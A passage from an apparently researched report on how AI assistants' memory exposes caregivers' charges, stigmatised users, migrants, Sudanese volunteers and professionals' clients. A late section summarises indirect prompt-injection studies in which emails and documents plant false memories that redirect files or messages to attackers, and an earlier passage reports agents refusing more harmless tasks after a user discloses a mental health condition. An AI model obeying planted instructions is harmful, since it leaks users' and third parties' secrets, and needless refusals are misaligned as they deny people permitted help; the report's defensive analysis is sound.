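Adults may also need someone else to manage their accounts. *Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults* (Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey, 2019) reports interviews with six American couples in which one partner cared for the other, who had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing but isn't dementia).

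The researchers borrowed the two kinds of risk in their title from work on falls. Keeping an older man in a wheelchair after a fall prevents another fall, but he loses the chance to regain strength and independence. Similarly, a wife who takes over her husband's email may protect him from fraud while cutting him off from friends. Carers who hold the passwords can also leak information, embarrass the person they look after or act against that person's interests.

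The couples answered questions together. Mentis and colleagues defend this as a way to help the impaired partner take part, and they saw no sign of carers dominating. But when Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed a parent and child together, the child's answers mirrored the parent's, so the researchers held the remaining interviews separately. A husband who was uneasy about his wife reading his email might well not have said so in front of her. The title of a follow-up by Mentis, Madjaroff and colleagues, *The Illusion of Choice in Discussing Cybersecurity Safeguards*, suggests a more pessimistic view of how much say the impaired partner has.

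People with dementia or mild cognitive impairment are going online more, according to Talbot, Lovett and colleagues (2026), in *Online safety challenges in dementia and mild cognitive impairment*. If a man with one of these conditions shared an assistant with his partner, each could be exposed to the other's private worries. He might ask whether he is becoming a burden, and she might ask what a care home costs. Either could then receive an answer shaped by the other's question before either was ready to talk about it.

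Mixing up two people could also be physically dangerous. If the wife asked which painkiller to take and ChatGPT answered based on her husband's prescriptions, the advice might be wrong for her.

### How the four factors do on the three tests

| Factor | Reach | Added exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Passes where people share phones or logins | Passes, because memory can survive the deletion of a chat | Not shown |
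| Resource or time constraints | Passes for people who share to save money; less certain for people in poverty | Passes on a shared login | Not shown |
| Reliance on a third party | Passes when the helper has the password | Passes for thoughts kept from the helper | Not shown |
| Underserved accessibility needs | Passes mainly through helpers | Mixed, because assistants can also replace helpers | Not shown |

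None of these factors has been shown to predict harm, because the Korean and Saudi researchers did not compare harm between people with and without each factor. A survey could begin to test this by asking people who share accounts and people who have their own the same questions about unwanted disclosures.

The best reason to expect social norms to increase exposure is that people's existing defences may stop working. Deleting a call record removes it from the phone, but an assistant may keep a memory based on a deleted chat. A woman who has successfully hidden things by deleting them for years could therefore be found out. Where sharing is customary, outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether she agreed to it or was coerced.

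The evidence on money is limited because the Korean interviewees were being thrifty, whereas the risk factor concerns unusual hardship. They included engineers, nurses and pharmaceutical sales representatives, and one thought a premium plan was wasteful for a single person. Someone in poverty can get a free private account if they have their own phone. Without a phone, they might sign in on a relative's phone or a library computer and forget to sign out. Lack of time could also matter, since people in a hurry are less likely to check what an assistant has stored.

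Reliance on a third party easily passes the reach test, but a helper who runs someone's email and bank account already knows a great deal about them. The assistant can also reveal what the person wouldn't tell the helper, including doubts about the helper. For example, an older man might ask ChatGPT whether his son is allowed to sell the house. If the son has the password, he could read the question, which may hurt his feelings if he is honest and would alert him to his father's suspicion if he isn't.

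Accessibility needs could reduce or increase the risk of harm. People with visual impairments who once sent photographs to online workers can ask an assistant to describe them instead, so strangers don't see private details such as a credit card on the table. But managing an assistant's memory requires attention and recall. Someone who can't remember whether he made a purchase may also be unable to tell whether an entry on the memory page came from him, his wife or a mistake by ChatGPT.

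## Marginalisation, stigma and legal exposure

The harm a revealed secret causes often depends on how other people regard the secret. If a shared assistant reveals to a flatmate that someone has gout, the flatmate may tease them. The same mistake may force someone with HIV to find somewhere else to live.

Two of the ten factors describe these outside pressures. Marginalisation is society's mistreatment or exclusion of people over their identity or experiences, while legal or political risk comes from governments and their laws. Some people face both. In the research Warford and colleagues reviewed, undocumented immigrants in the United States faced online hate as well as deportation, and some worried about posting on social media because they thought the government was watching.

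A remembered fact can hurt a marginalised person if someone learns it, if someone threatens to reveal it, or if the assistant gives the person worse help because of it. Keeping the account private doesn't prevent the third harm, because that harm doesn't require an attacker.

### What ChatGPT kept from conversations about health

People often ask assistants about health, so it is a good place to look for stigmatised facts. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited the donors through Clickworker, an online work platform. In February 2026, the donors exported and uploaded their whole history and gave their age, gender and country. Software then replaced names, places and phone numbers with neutral labels. The researchers excluded people who sent ten messages or fewer, which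 left 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users.

Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta, labelled the conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. Of these, 8% concerned what the researchers call stigmatised conditions, which include mental illness, sexually transmitted infections, reproductive health and drug use. Two researchers checked 200 cases and judged the model right in 94% of them. However, the model was instructed to assume that a symptom belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise, so some of these disclosures may have been about a child or a friend.

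The donated files also contained 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for requests such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. They found a request in only 4.64% of cases, so ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 95.36% unprompted. Dash and colleagues had found almost the same figure among European users by searching for English phrases. The agreement makes it much less likely that missed requests in other languages explain the result.

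Many users probably do not expect an assistant to remember what they said after a conversation ends. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, and a substantial group thought that an assistant's memory lasted only as long as the conversation. Someone who believes this has little reason to be careful with a passing question about a rash.

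#### Did passing symptoms become diagnoses?

Zaman and Hoque also claim that ChatGPT selectively turned temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. They give examples with identifying details changed. One entry recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever", and another recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

The entry about the cough is worrying, even though it isn't a diagnosis, because it doesn't say when the user had the symptom. It may be false within a fortnight, and an assistant that reads it months later could treat a past infection as a chronic illness. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in assistants' memory, includes a similar risk in mental health support, in which an assistant treats an early, tentative impression as a settled diagnosis even though the user's symptoms have changed.

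The study's overall figures give the claim little support.

| Measure | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing health information | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Given a risk score above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Given a high or extreme risk score | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health items | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health items | 8.1% | 4.7% |

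The model's health labels and risk scores contradict each other, which casts doubt on the finding that health information was twice as common in memory as in conversations. The model labelled 2,899 memory entries as health information but scored only 1,291 entries above 1, where a score of 1 means no personal health data. At least 1,608 entries were therefore labelled as health information but not scored as such. Most of the health labels were for a user's age, gender or job, which matter to a doctor but are hardly sensitive medical information on their own.

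By risk score, memory was about as sensitive as the conversations it came from. Symptoms made up a smaller share of health items in memory than in the conversations, which could mean that ChatGPT rewrote them as conditions or didn't save them. Telling which would require tracing a large sample of symptoms from chat to memory and counting how many were rewritten and how many were left out.

The study shows that ChatGPT kept stigmatised facts without being asked. It found 135 entries about stigmatised conditions, and even one can seriously harm someone if the wrong person reads it. The study covers ChatGPT's older saved memories. By September 2026 the researchers could no longer find memory entries in ChatGPT's data export, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the study on the newer system.

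### Facts that reach the wrong recipient

People with a stigmatised condition may need to mention it to get useful help, so they can't always protect themselves by keeping quiet. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults who used assistants or had cut back on them. Memory spared them from repeatedly explaining their needs. For example, a wheelchair user who has asked once for accessible places to take a date would presumably want the next list to be accessible too.

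But information about their disabilities also turned up where it didn't belong. The interviewer is also disabled, and her assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

Taheri and colleagues analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression isn't keeping it secret from everyone, but would be right to object if the doctor told their landlord. An assistant that uses one memory for every task can easily violate privacy in the same way.

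#### Sensitive facts stated outright

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. The researchers invented ten users, each with about 147 remembered facts, and asked models to write messages for them, such as a loan application or a note to a landlord. Each task had some facts that the recipient needed and many more that they did not. GPT-5 classified the facts from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the study counted a fact only when all three classifications agreed.

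A model failed on a fact if it revealed that fact inappropriately in any of its five drafts of any message, across all the tasks. This measure is demanding, because a fact with a 5% chance of appearing in any one draft would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of appearing in at least one of five. But a worst-case measure suits the subject, because a person can't take back even one disclosure.

With one draft per task, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five drafts, the figure reached 25.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 14.8%, but it left out more than half of what recipients needed. Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B had the highest, 69.1%.

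The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. GPT-5 told a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some it didn't. The models also shared facts from unrelated subjects. A message negotiating a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and a message about benefits to a personnel department included a divorce case number. Telling GPT-5 to share only the bare minimum reduced the leaks but also made it leave out necessary facts.

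These rates probably overstate what users of current products face, because the researchers gave the model every memory for every task, no user read the messages before they were sent, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results may also be hard to check, since *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the published data has no labels. Some labels may be missing deliberately, because the original team left ambiguous cases unlabelled.

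Newer models don't necessarily protect private information better. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model further to be more helpful can worsen its results on the same test. A model trained to be helpful may treat everything it has stored about a user as potentially useful to the recipient.

#### Sensitive facts that a recipient can guess

A model can reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a work trip and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The reply never mentions diabetes, but a colleague who reads it could guess that the user has it.

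The researchers gave models the memories of ten invented people. They supplemented each person's memories with records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, being Muslim or having a low income. The model then answered a routine request about travel, meals or scheduling that did not require those records. A second model read only the reply and guessed up to three times about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the second model guessed correctly when the reply was written without the sensitive records.

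| Model | Stated the attribute | Attribute guessed | Stated it when told not to overshare | Guessed when told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

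When told not to overshare, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the second model could still guess it in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not solve the problem. The clues included a request to be back before sundown on Friday, a preference for fully cooked food, and a longer ride to save money.

This casts doubt on a precaution that disabled people already take. Participants in Taheri and colleagues' study mostly told assistants their needs rather than their diagnoses, which they shared mainly for medical questions or when the label would help. But a list of medical supplies can identify an illness as well as its name does. Huang and colleagues tested a similar precaution by deleting attribute names from the stored records. With the instruction not to overshare, the second model's best single guess was right 20.6% of the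 time, compared with 21.0% before the deletion.

However, the guessing model searched more closely than most readers would, because it was told to look for private attributes. It also succeeded if any of five replies gave one away. Most hotel clerks just want to know when the guest will arrive, but a manager who already suspects that an employee is pregnant may read more closely.

Reading the draft first may not help much either. The tenant would probably notice and delete a sentence about a suspended nursing licence, but a request for an aisle seat near the toilets could just look considerate and stay in.

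### Threats to reveal a secret

Threatening to reveal a secret can do harm even if the secret never comes out. Warford and colleagues report that attackers have used stigmatised information to coerce people, with consequences including sexual violence. Those cases come from research on earlier technology, and the studies of assistants above did not test for blackmail, so we can only infer what an assistant's memory would add to this risk.

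A blackmailer needs something that will convince the people the victim is afraid of. In a hypothetical case, a man briefly gets into his ex-girlfriend's ChatGPT account and photographs a line about an abortion on the memory page. The line would be more convenient for him than a long chat because it is short and needs no explanation, but it would also be easier to deny. She could say that the software had got it wrong, or that she had asked on behalf of a friend.

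Stigma also affects how much it helps a person to deny what an assistant has recorded about them. An employer who needs proof before dismissing someone might accept that a machine-written note is unreliable, but a family that regards the suspicion itself as a disgrace might not care whether the note is true. Even a false note could then be used to blackmail that person.

### Worse help because of who the user is

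An assistant that remembers a user's identity may answer them differently, and sometimes it should. For example, a list of accessible places is more useful to a wheelchair user than a general list. To detect unfair treatment, researchers need questions whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking.

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. In one question, a man unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose the emotion he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is. Each model took the test with no user profile, with the profile of a privileged person, and with a version of the same person who had less money, fewer connections and more obstacles.

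Six models did significantly better with the privileged profiles, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. One did better with the disadvantaged profiles, and the other eight showed no significant difference. The test had only 33 questions after the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably vary between groups, so each question was worth about three percentage points.

Having a profile at all often mattered more than its contents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. Most of the drop therefore came from irrelevant personal information, and it affected privileged users as well.

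A second experiment varied gender, age, religion and ethnicity separately. Several models were less accurate for Muslim, non-binary or older users, but the pattern was inconsistent. Qwen3 4B, for instance, was more accurate for Muslim and non-binary users. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the researchers reduced the gap in two small models with only 500 training examples. The results are good evidence that a remembered identity can affect an answer that should not depend on it, but weak evidence about which groups get worse answers today.

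*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with a short user biography that sometimes disclosed a mental health condition. The disclosure could make them refuse more harmless tasks and do worse on others. They also refused harmful requests more often, so the cause may have been general caution rather than stigma, and the paper does not establish which. In either case, people who disclose a mental health condition may get less help with ordinary tasks. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

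Milder obstacles also matter. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models asked for unnecessary clarification more often when users stated their identity. One such question is trivial, but a user whose assistant remembers their identity might face one every day.

Deleting a memory of a user's identity would not always restore equal treatment, because the user's wording can also suggest that identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers to questions on topics such as medical problems and eligibility for government benefits, depending on the ethnicity and gender that a user's wording suggested. Memory could make this worse by carrying the identity into conversations where the wording doesn't suggest it.

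Users can rarely detect such differences, because they don't see the answer someone else would have got. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports an exception, in which one of 25 participants said that ChatGPT became passive-aggressive and refused some questions about gender after it recognised that they were non-binary. The participant couldn't check this impression by rerunning the conversation as another person.

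### When officials want the record

A government can get at someone's chats through the company that holds them or through the person's phone.

#### Through the company

The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI and the chats that have become public in American civil cases show that a court can override a user's decision to delete a chat or keep it private. Neither is an example of a state pursuing someone for their identity or beliefs.

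Memory probably adds little for an investigator who has a complete chat history and can search it with software. It could matter more when the user has deleted the original chats but a memory of them remains. Companies' published counts of government requests don't show how often this happens to marginalised people, because a count doesn't show whether the users were suspected fraudsters or asylum seekers.

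An assistant's memory is most clearly dangerous where something people commonly ask about is also a crime. A woman in a country that prosecutes women for having abortions might ask an assistant in March what to eat in early pregnancy and in April how long bleeding normally lasts, then delete both chats. If the assistant has kept a note that she is pregnant and later changes it to the past tense, the note could help a prosecutor even if she had a miscarriage.

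An assistant could also reveal the status of a migrant without papers to someone who then reports them to the authorities. In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models wrote to landlords, employers and banks. If an assistant hinted to a landlord about a tenant's immigration status, the landlord could report the tenant, or threaten to whenever the tenant complained about the heating. Neither the reporting nor the threat is a documented case.

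#### Through the phone

The clearest evidence about phones comes from Sudan, where a civil war began in April 2023. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network named after the WhatsApp groups where it started. They surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15, some of whom worked in areas held by different armed forces. Two members of the research team belong to the network.

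Of those surveyed, 55% used generative AI in their work. The war had made it more useful, because reaching doctors and engineers was often too dangerous. One volunteer said that if a girl in a shelter had a seizure, taking her to a doctor could put her life at risk, so asking an AI would be quickest.

But carrying a phone could get someone detained or killed. Armed men searched phones and could treat messages, search histories or social media activity as proof of support for the other side. A medical volunteer who had worked on the front line said that at the time "having a phone was itself a crime". He left his at the hospital or hid it, and he didn't have it with him when he was arrested.

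Volunteers who used AI tried to limit what they told it. One used online storage for lists of women who had received help, but would not upload the lists to an AI tool. Another had the AI write the general description of a project and added the names and budget himself. Three others described similar limits but also described work in which they seemed to upload names, numbers or original records. The researchers couldn't tell whether these three had removed the identifying details first.

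The study documents fear and avoidance rather than harm from chat records. None of its accounts describes a fighter opening an assistant on a seized phone. Still, someone who reads search histories for signs of disloyalty would also want to read a chat history, and could ask an assistant with memory which side its user supports. The answer might be a guess based on a project report for a town that one side controls.

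Some volunteers also shared AI accounts because not everyone could pay for one. If a shared account had memory, a search of one volunteer's phone could expose what the others had typed, even if they had left their own phones at home.

### How the factors do on the three tests

Marginalisation alone does little to help an attacker reach someone's assistant. In the survey by Thomas and colleagues, LGBTQ+ people were only slightly more likely than others to have had an account hacked by someone they knew. Marginalisation passes the reach test mainly when another risk factor is also present, such as a hostile relative or a shared login.

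Assistants that write to other people are an exception, because they can reveal a fact about the user to a landlord or colleague who never tried to find it out. An assistant can also treat the user worse even when no one else is involved.

Legal or political risk passes the reach test wherever officials or armed groups can seize phones or force companies to hand over records. This is possible in many places. The chance of it happening to any one user is usually small, but it may be high for a volunteer stopped at a checkpoint in Sudan.

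In some circumstances, memory and personalisation can expose stigmatised or legally risky information that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A manager who sees a personalised message hinting at an employee's pregnancy learns something that she could not have found in the employee's work email. Police can find information in an assistant's memory that a search of the phone would have missed because the user had deleted the original chat. Memory adds less exposure if the chats are still there.

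Neither factor has been shown to predict harm. Zaman and Hoque compared users by gender, age and country but did not ask who belonged to a marginalised group. High-risk conversations made up 4.1% of women's conversations and 3.4% of men's, and the share was 5.5% in Brazil and 3.2% in Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque suggest that Pakistani users keep health matters within the family, but India's share was also 3.2%. These figures measure what people disclosed, and nobody has counted how many were harmed by disclosing it.

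### Does stigma affect exposure or only its severity?

In the formula for expected harm, stigma most clearly raises severity. The study by Huang and colleagues gives some support for this. Its ten attributes included insomnia and gout as well as religion and poverty, and most of them leaked across a wide range of tasks. The researchers chose them because they all affect everyday arrangements. A criminal record might be far more stigmatised than gout and yet have no effect on a dinner reservation.

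Stigma may also affect whether people tell an assistant a sensitive fact at all. Someone who is afraid to tell friends or a doctor about an addiction may tell an assistant because it won't be shocked. Disabled people often have to disclose personal information to get a usable answer. Fear can also lead people to withhold information, as it did for the Sudanese volunteers who kept names out of AI tools. Taheri and colleagues found both reactions. Whether participants disclosed more to an assistant than to people depended on whether they thought of it as a listener who wouldn't judge them or as a company that kept their data.

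Suppose, for illustration, that a leak about HIV is 20 times as harmful as a leak about gout. All else equal, the expected harm is also 20 times as large. If people with HIV are twice as likely as people with gout to tell an assistant about their condition, the ratio rises to 40. If they are half as likely, it is still 10. Stigma could therefore help predict who would be hurt most by a leak, even if it turned out to be a poor predictor of whose information leaks.

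Unequal treatment is an exception to this pattern, because it can happen only to people whose identity the assistant has stored or inferred. Each instance may be minor, such as a needless question or a less perceptive answer. But it can happen without a break-in or a misdirected email, and it could recur for as long as the person uses the assistant.

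## Sensitive resources, prominence and access to other at-risk people

Some of the confidential information people share with an assistant is about someone else. A nurse may ask ChatGPT to tidy up her notes on a patient, or a reporter may ask it to summarise an interview with an official who was not supposed to talk. An attacker with no interest in the nurse or the reporter might still want this information.

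Three of the ten factors help explain whom such an attacker would choose: access to a sensitive resource (data, credentials or money), access to other at-risk users, and prominence (standing out, through fame or otherwise). Warford and colleagues call attacks that use one person to reach another "stepping-stone attacks". An attacker may, for example, target an elementary school teacher to reach the pupils. Celebrities have fans who feel they know them personally, which raises the risk of stalking.

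The factors can also combine. Campaign workers in the United States had access to sensitive resources, but attackers seeking those resources were more likely to single out prominent politicians.

### Does memory give everyone a sensitive resource?

In most of the cases Warford's team reviewed, people had access to the sensitive resource through their work. For example, a nurse may be able to open a patient's medical records. This factor wasn't meant to cover personal secrets such as the nurse's own depression, though that may expose her to stigma.

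Software researchers use the phrase "sensitive resources" differently. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the user's own data, such as the phone's location, which phone apps need permission to access.

Memory seems to bring the two meanings together, because it collects a person's own data into something an outsider might want to steal. Someone could therefore argue as follows:

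1. People are at greater risk if they can reach something that attackers want.
2. Attackers want stores of people's confidences.
3. Everyone who uses an assistant with memory can reach such a store.
4. Therefore, everyone who uses an assistant with memory is at greater risk.

Attackers plausibly want these stores. Check Point Research, which found a hidden way to get data out of ChatGPT, points out that users discuss their symptoms and debts with ChatGPT and upload contracts, lab results and identity documents. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers will try to steal data from an agent's memory through malicious or compromised outside tools.

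The definition of a sensitive resource can probably include a valuable store of the user's own secrets, as well as things that belong to someone else, such as an employer's records. Matthews and colleagues count being wealthy as access to a sensitive resource, and a wealthy person's money is their own.

The more serious problem is that a factor everyone has can't be used to tell people apart, as with the abuse victims whom police assess using the DASH form. Researchers could still compare people who use memory with people who turn it off. That would be a useful test of whether the feature is dangerous, but it would not show which users are most at risk.

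#### A narrower version

A better proposal is that risk rises with how much a person has confided to the assistant. This amount varies between people. Nearly half the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues had no specially protected data in ChatGPT's memory.

However, a stranger can't see how much someone has confided before getting into their account. Suppose a thief who steals passwords at random has a 1% chance of getting into either of two accounts. One contains a single damaging fact, and the other contains 50 facts that are each as damaging. The second account's owner faces 50 times the expected harm but is no more likely to be attacked. The amount confided is therefore a better predictor of how much harm a break-in would do than of who will suffer one.

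Work is different because outsiders can often see it. A hospital's website lists its doctors, and a newspaper prints its reporters' names. An attacker can choose a finance director by job title alone, without knowing anything about her chats. The original factor can therefore help predict who gets attacked, while the extended one mostly can't unless the attacker is someone like a husband or colleague who can guess what she has been typing.

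### Three people who hold other people's secrets

Many professionals have a duty to keep confidential what clients, patients or sources tell them. An assistant's memory can make that duty harder to meet. The three cases below are hypothetical.

#### A clinician who pastes case notes

A psychiatrist in a small town uses her personal ChatGPT account to turn rough notes into a referral letter. She removes the patient's name but leaves in that he is a head teacher, has bipolar disorder and recently attempted suicide. She deletes the chat afterwards.

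ChatGPT may still have saved some of this, and an audit by Jarin and colleagues found that pasted text is particularly likely to end up in memory. If someone later steals her password and asks about her recent cases, the answer could identify the patient, since the town may have only one or two head teachers. An assistant could also reveal the details without a theft by including them in an email.

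The patient would suffer most. He never agreed to the use of ChatGPT, and he can't check what the psychiatrist's memory page contains. The psychiatrist might face a complaint or lose her licence. ChatGPT could also mistake the notes for a description of her, and a thief might then think she was the one with bipolar disorder.

#### A journalist whose assistant remembers a source

A reporter is careful never to type his source's name, but over two months he asks his assistant to suggest a quiet café near the transport ministry, help with a form that only a few officials handle, and suggest a present for a new grandmother. No single request identifies her, but an assistant with memory could combine them into a description that fits only her.

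The source could lose her job or go to prison. The reporter would probably keep his job, though other sources might stop trusting him. He has all three risk factors, because he holds sensitive documents, can lead an attacker to someone else at risk, and signs his stories, so an investigator looking for the leak knows whose account to try.

#### A refuge worker who plans the school run

A worker at a women's refuge asks an AI assistant to organise lifts to school, and gives it the children's first names and schools. One resident has already replaced her phone and closed her old accounts, so her former husband can't find her through her own devices. He finds the worker's name on the charity's website and tricks her into giving him her password.

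He needs only the name of a school. The resident and her children could be in mortal danger even though she did everything right, and she could not delete the information because it was in someone else's account. If he turns up at the refuge, the worker may be in danger too.

Some attackers can gain access to a device without tricking its owner. Warford and colleagues mention that staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross had to hand over their devices to meet armed groups, which might have used the information on the devices for their own purposes. An assistant left signed in on such a device could reveal the people the staff were trying to help.

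In all three cases, the information probably also exists in a hospital system, a notebook or the refuge's files. The new exposure comes from copying it into an account that the original's protections don't cover. This exposure is much greater with a personal account that has a reused password than with an employer-provided assistant that only the same staff can open.

### How a stranger could plant or extract a memory

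An outsider can sometimes manipulate an assistant without a password, through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the assistant may follow them when it processes that material for its user. If the assistant saves one of these instructions to memory, the effect can last into later conversations.

#### Planting false memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. Some memories were about preferences or beliefs. Others were about actions, such as a claim that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which would send the user's later work to the attacker.

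GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of those about actions when it managed its own memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The attack's success depended heavily on its text, which the researchers had used other models to refine over many attempts. A cruder attack, which put the false memory in a fake customer review, worked on GPT-5.5 less than 5% of the time.

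A stored false memory had little effect until the user asked about something related. In tasks involving actions, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory for 94–98% of related tasks and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Counting every stage from storage to behaviour, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

The researchers also took some attacks that had already worked and tried them on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the weakness exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

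Email is a more natural way to target a chosen person, since anyone who knows the address can use it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent single emails to personal agents that read their users' inboxes. An attack succeeded only if the email planted a false memory, the agent's visible reply didn't reveal it, and the memory changed what the agent did later. This happened in 87.5% of 56 test cases with OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running on GPT-5.4; the figure was 71.4% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker got only one attempt and no feedback, but the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the victim used such an agent and didn't routinely check its memory.

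*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) simulated an office assistant that handled emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an attacker's email said that a colleague's address had changed, and the agent later sent the attacker messages meant for that colleague. Across five kinds of agent and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and the attacks changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. When asked to look for hidden attacks, ChatGPT caught 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written politely.

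The design of an agent's memory also affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the agent Hermes was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, partly because Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

#### Getting information out

For the psychiatrist's patient, a leak matters more than a false memory. An attacker can cause a leak by planting a memory that instructs the agent to forward information, but whether this works depends on what the agent writes down. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports tests from October in which agents had to send a routine status email after an attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, information leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where the agent had stored a plain instruction to forward it. There were no leaks in the other 23 runs, where the agent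 had stored a warning, a note to check the request first, or nothing about the attacker's address.

An attacker can also try to extract information immediately. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a chatbot followed instructions hidden in web content in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). In a separate demonstration, ChatGPT put invented personal details into a web address and then requested it, which would let whoever ran the website read them.

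These experiments involved no real victims and mostly used simulated inboxes and settings the researchers controlled. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Defences can help, but attackers can adapt to them. Torres and colleagues cut their attack's average success to below 12% on three of the four models by screening memories before storage and before use. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a carefully worded warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about preferences and beliefs to 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers redesigned the attack to get around the warning.

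### Have attackers done this to anyone in particular?

So far, most real attempts to plant memories have been advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant and told it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses and targeted anyone who clicked. Microsoft didn't report how many assistants stored the message.

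Google searched an archive of public web pages for hidden instructions and found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and requests for AI systems to stay away. The few attempts to steal data were crude and looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low base. The security company Forcepoint also found real examples in its own search, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

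At least one person has had an agent's memory files stolen. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's files, including the keys to the agent and notes that probably described the user's daily life (The Hacker News, February 2026). The malware had no special feature for finding agents and copied anything that looked sensitive, so the victim was probably not chosen for the information the agent stored.

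OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another possible but less certain case, involving a flaw in how memory and connected services worked that OpenAI fixed in December 2025. According to the entry, thefts had already occurred, but its text is AI-generated, and security researchers rather than a victim revealed the flaw.

Attackers have targeted particular people through routes other than AI assistants. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) describes a campaign against fewer than ten people, in which hackers proposed working together on AI, then sent their targets to websites that stole passwords. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hackers were after cloud accounts. A stolen cloud account might also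 give attackers access to an assistant that the victim signs in to with it, though neither article reports that this happened.

In other cases, the attackers were the ones using the assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud network that used ChatGPT to write messages. The scammers often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who had ChatGPT write insults about Li Ying, a well-known Chinese dissident. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) covers a similar attempt against Japan's prime minister. In that case, the attacker's own confidential work was exposed because OpenAI could see what he had asked ChatGPT to do.

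| Incident | Whom the attackers chose | What they wanted | Part played by the victim's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons (Microsoft) | Anyone who clicked | Favourable recommendations | They tried to plant memories in it |
| Stolen OpenClaw files (Hudson Rock) | Probably anyone the malware infected | Passwords and other secrets | They took its memory files |
| False offers of AI collaboration (Reuters, DiMolfetta) | Fewer than ten experts | Email and cloud accounts | None reported |
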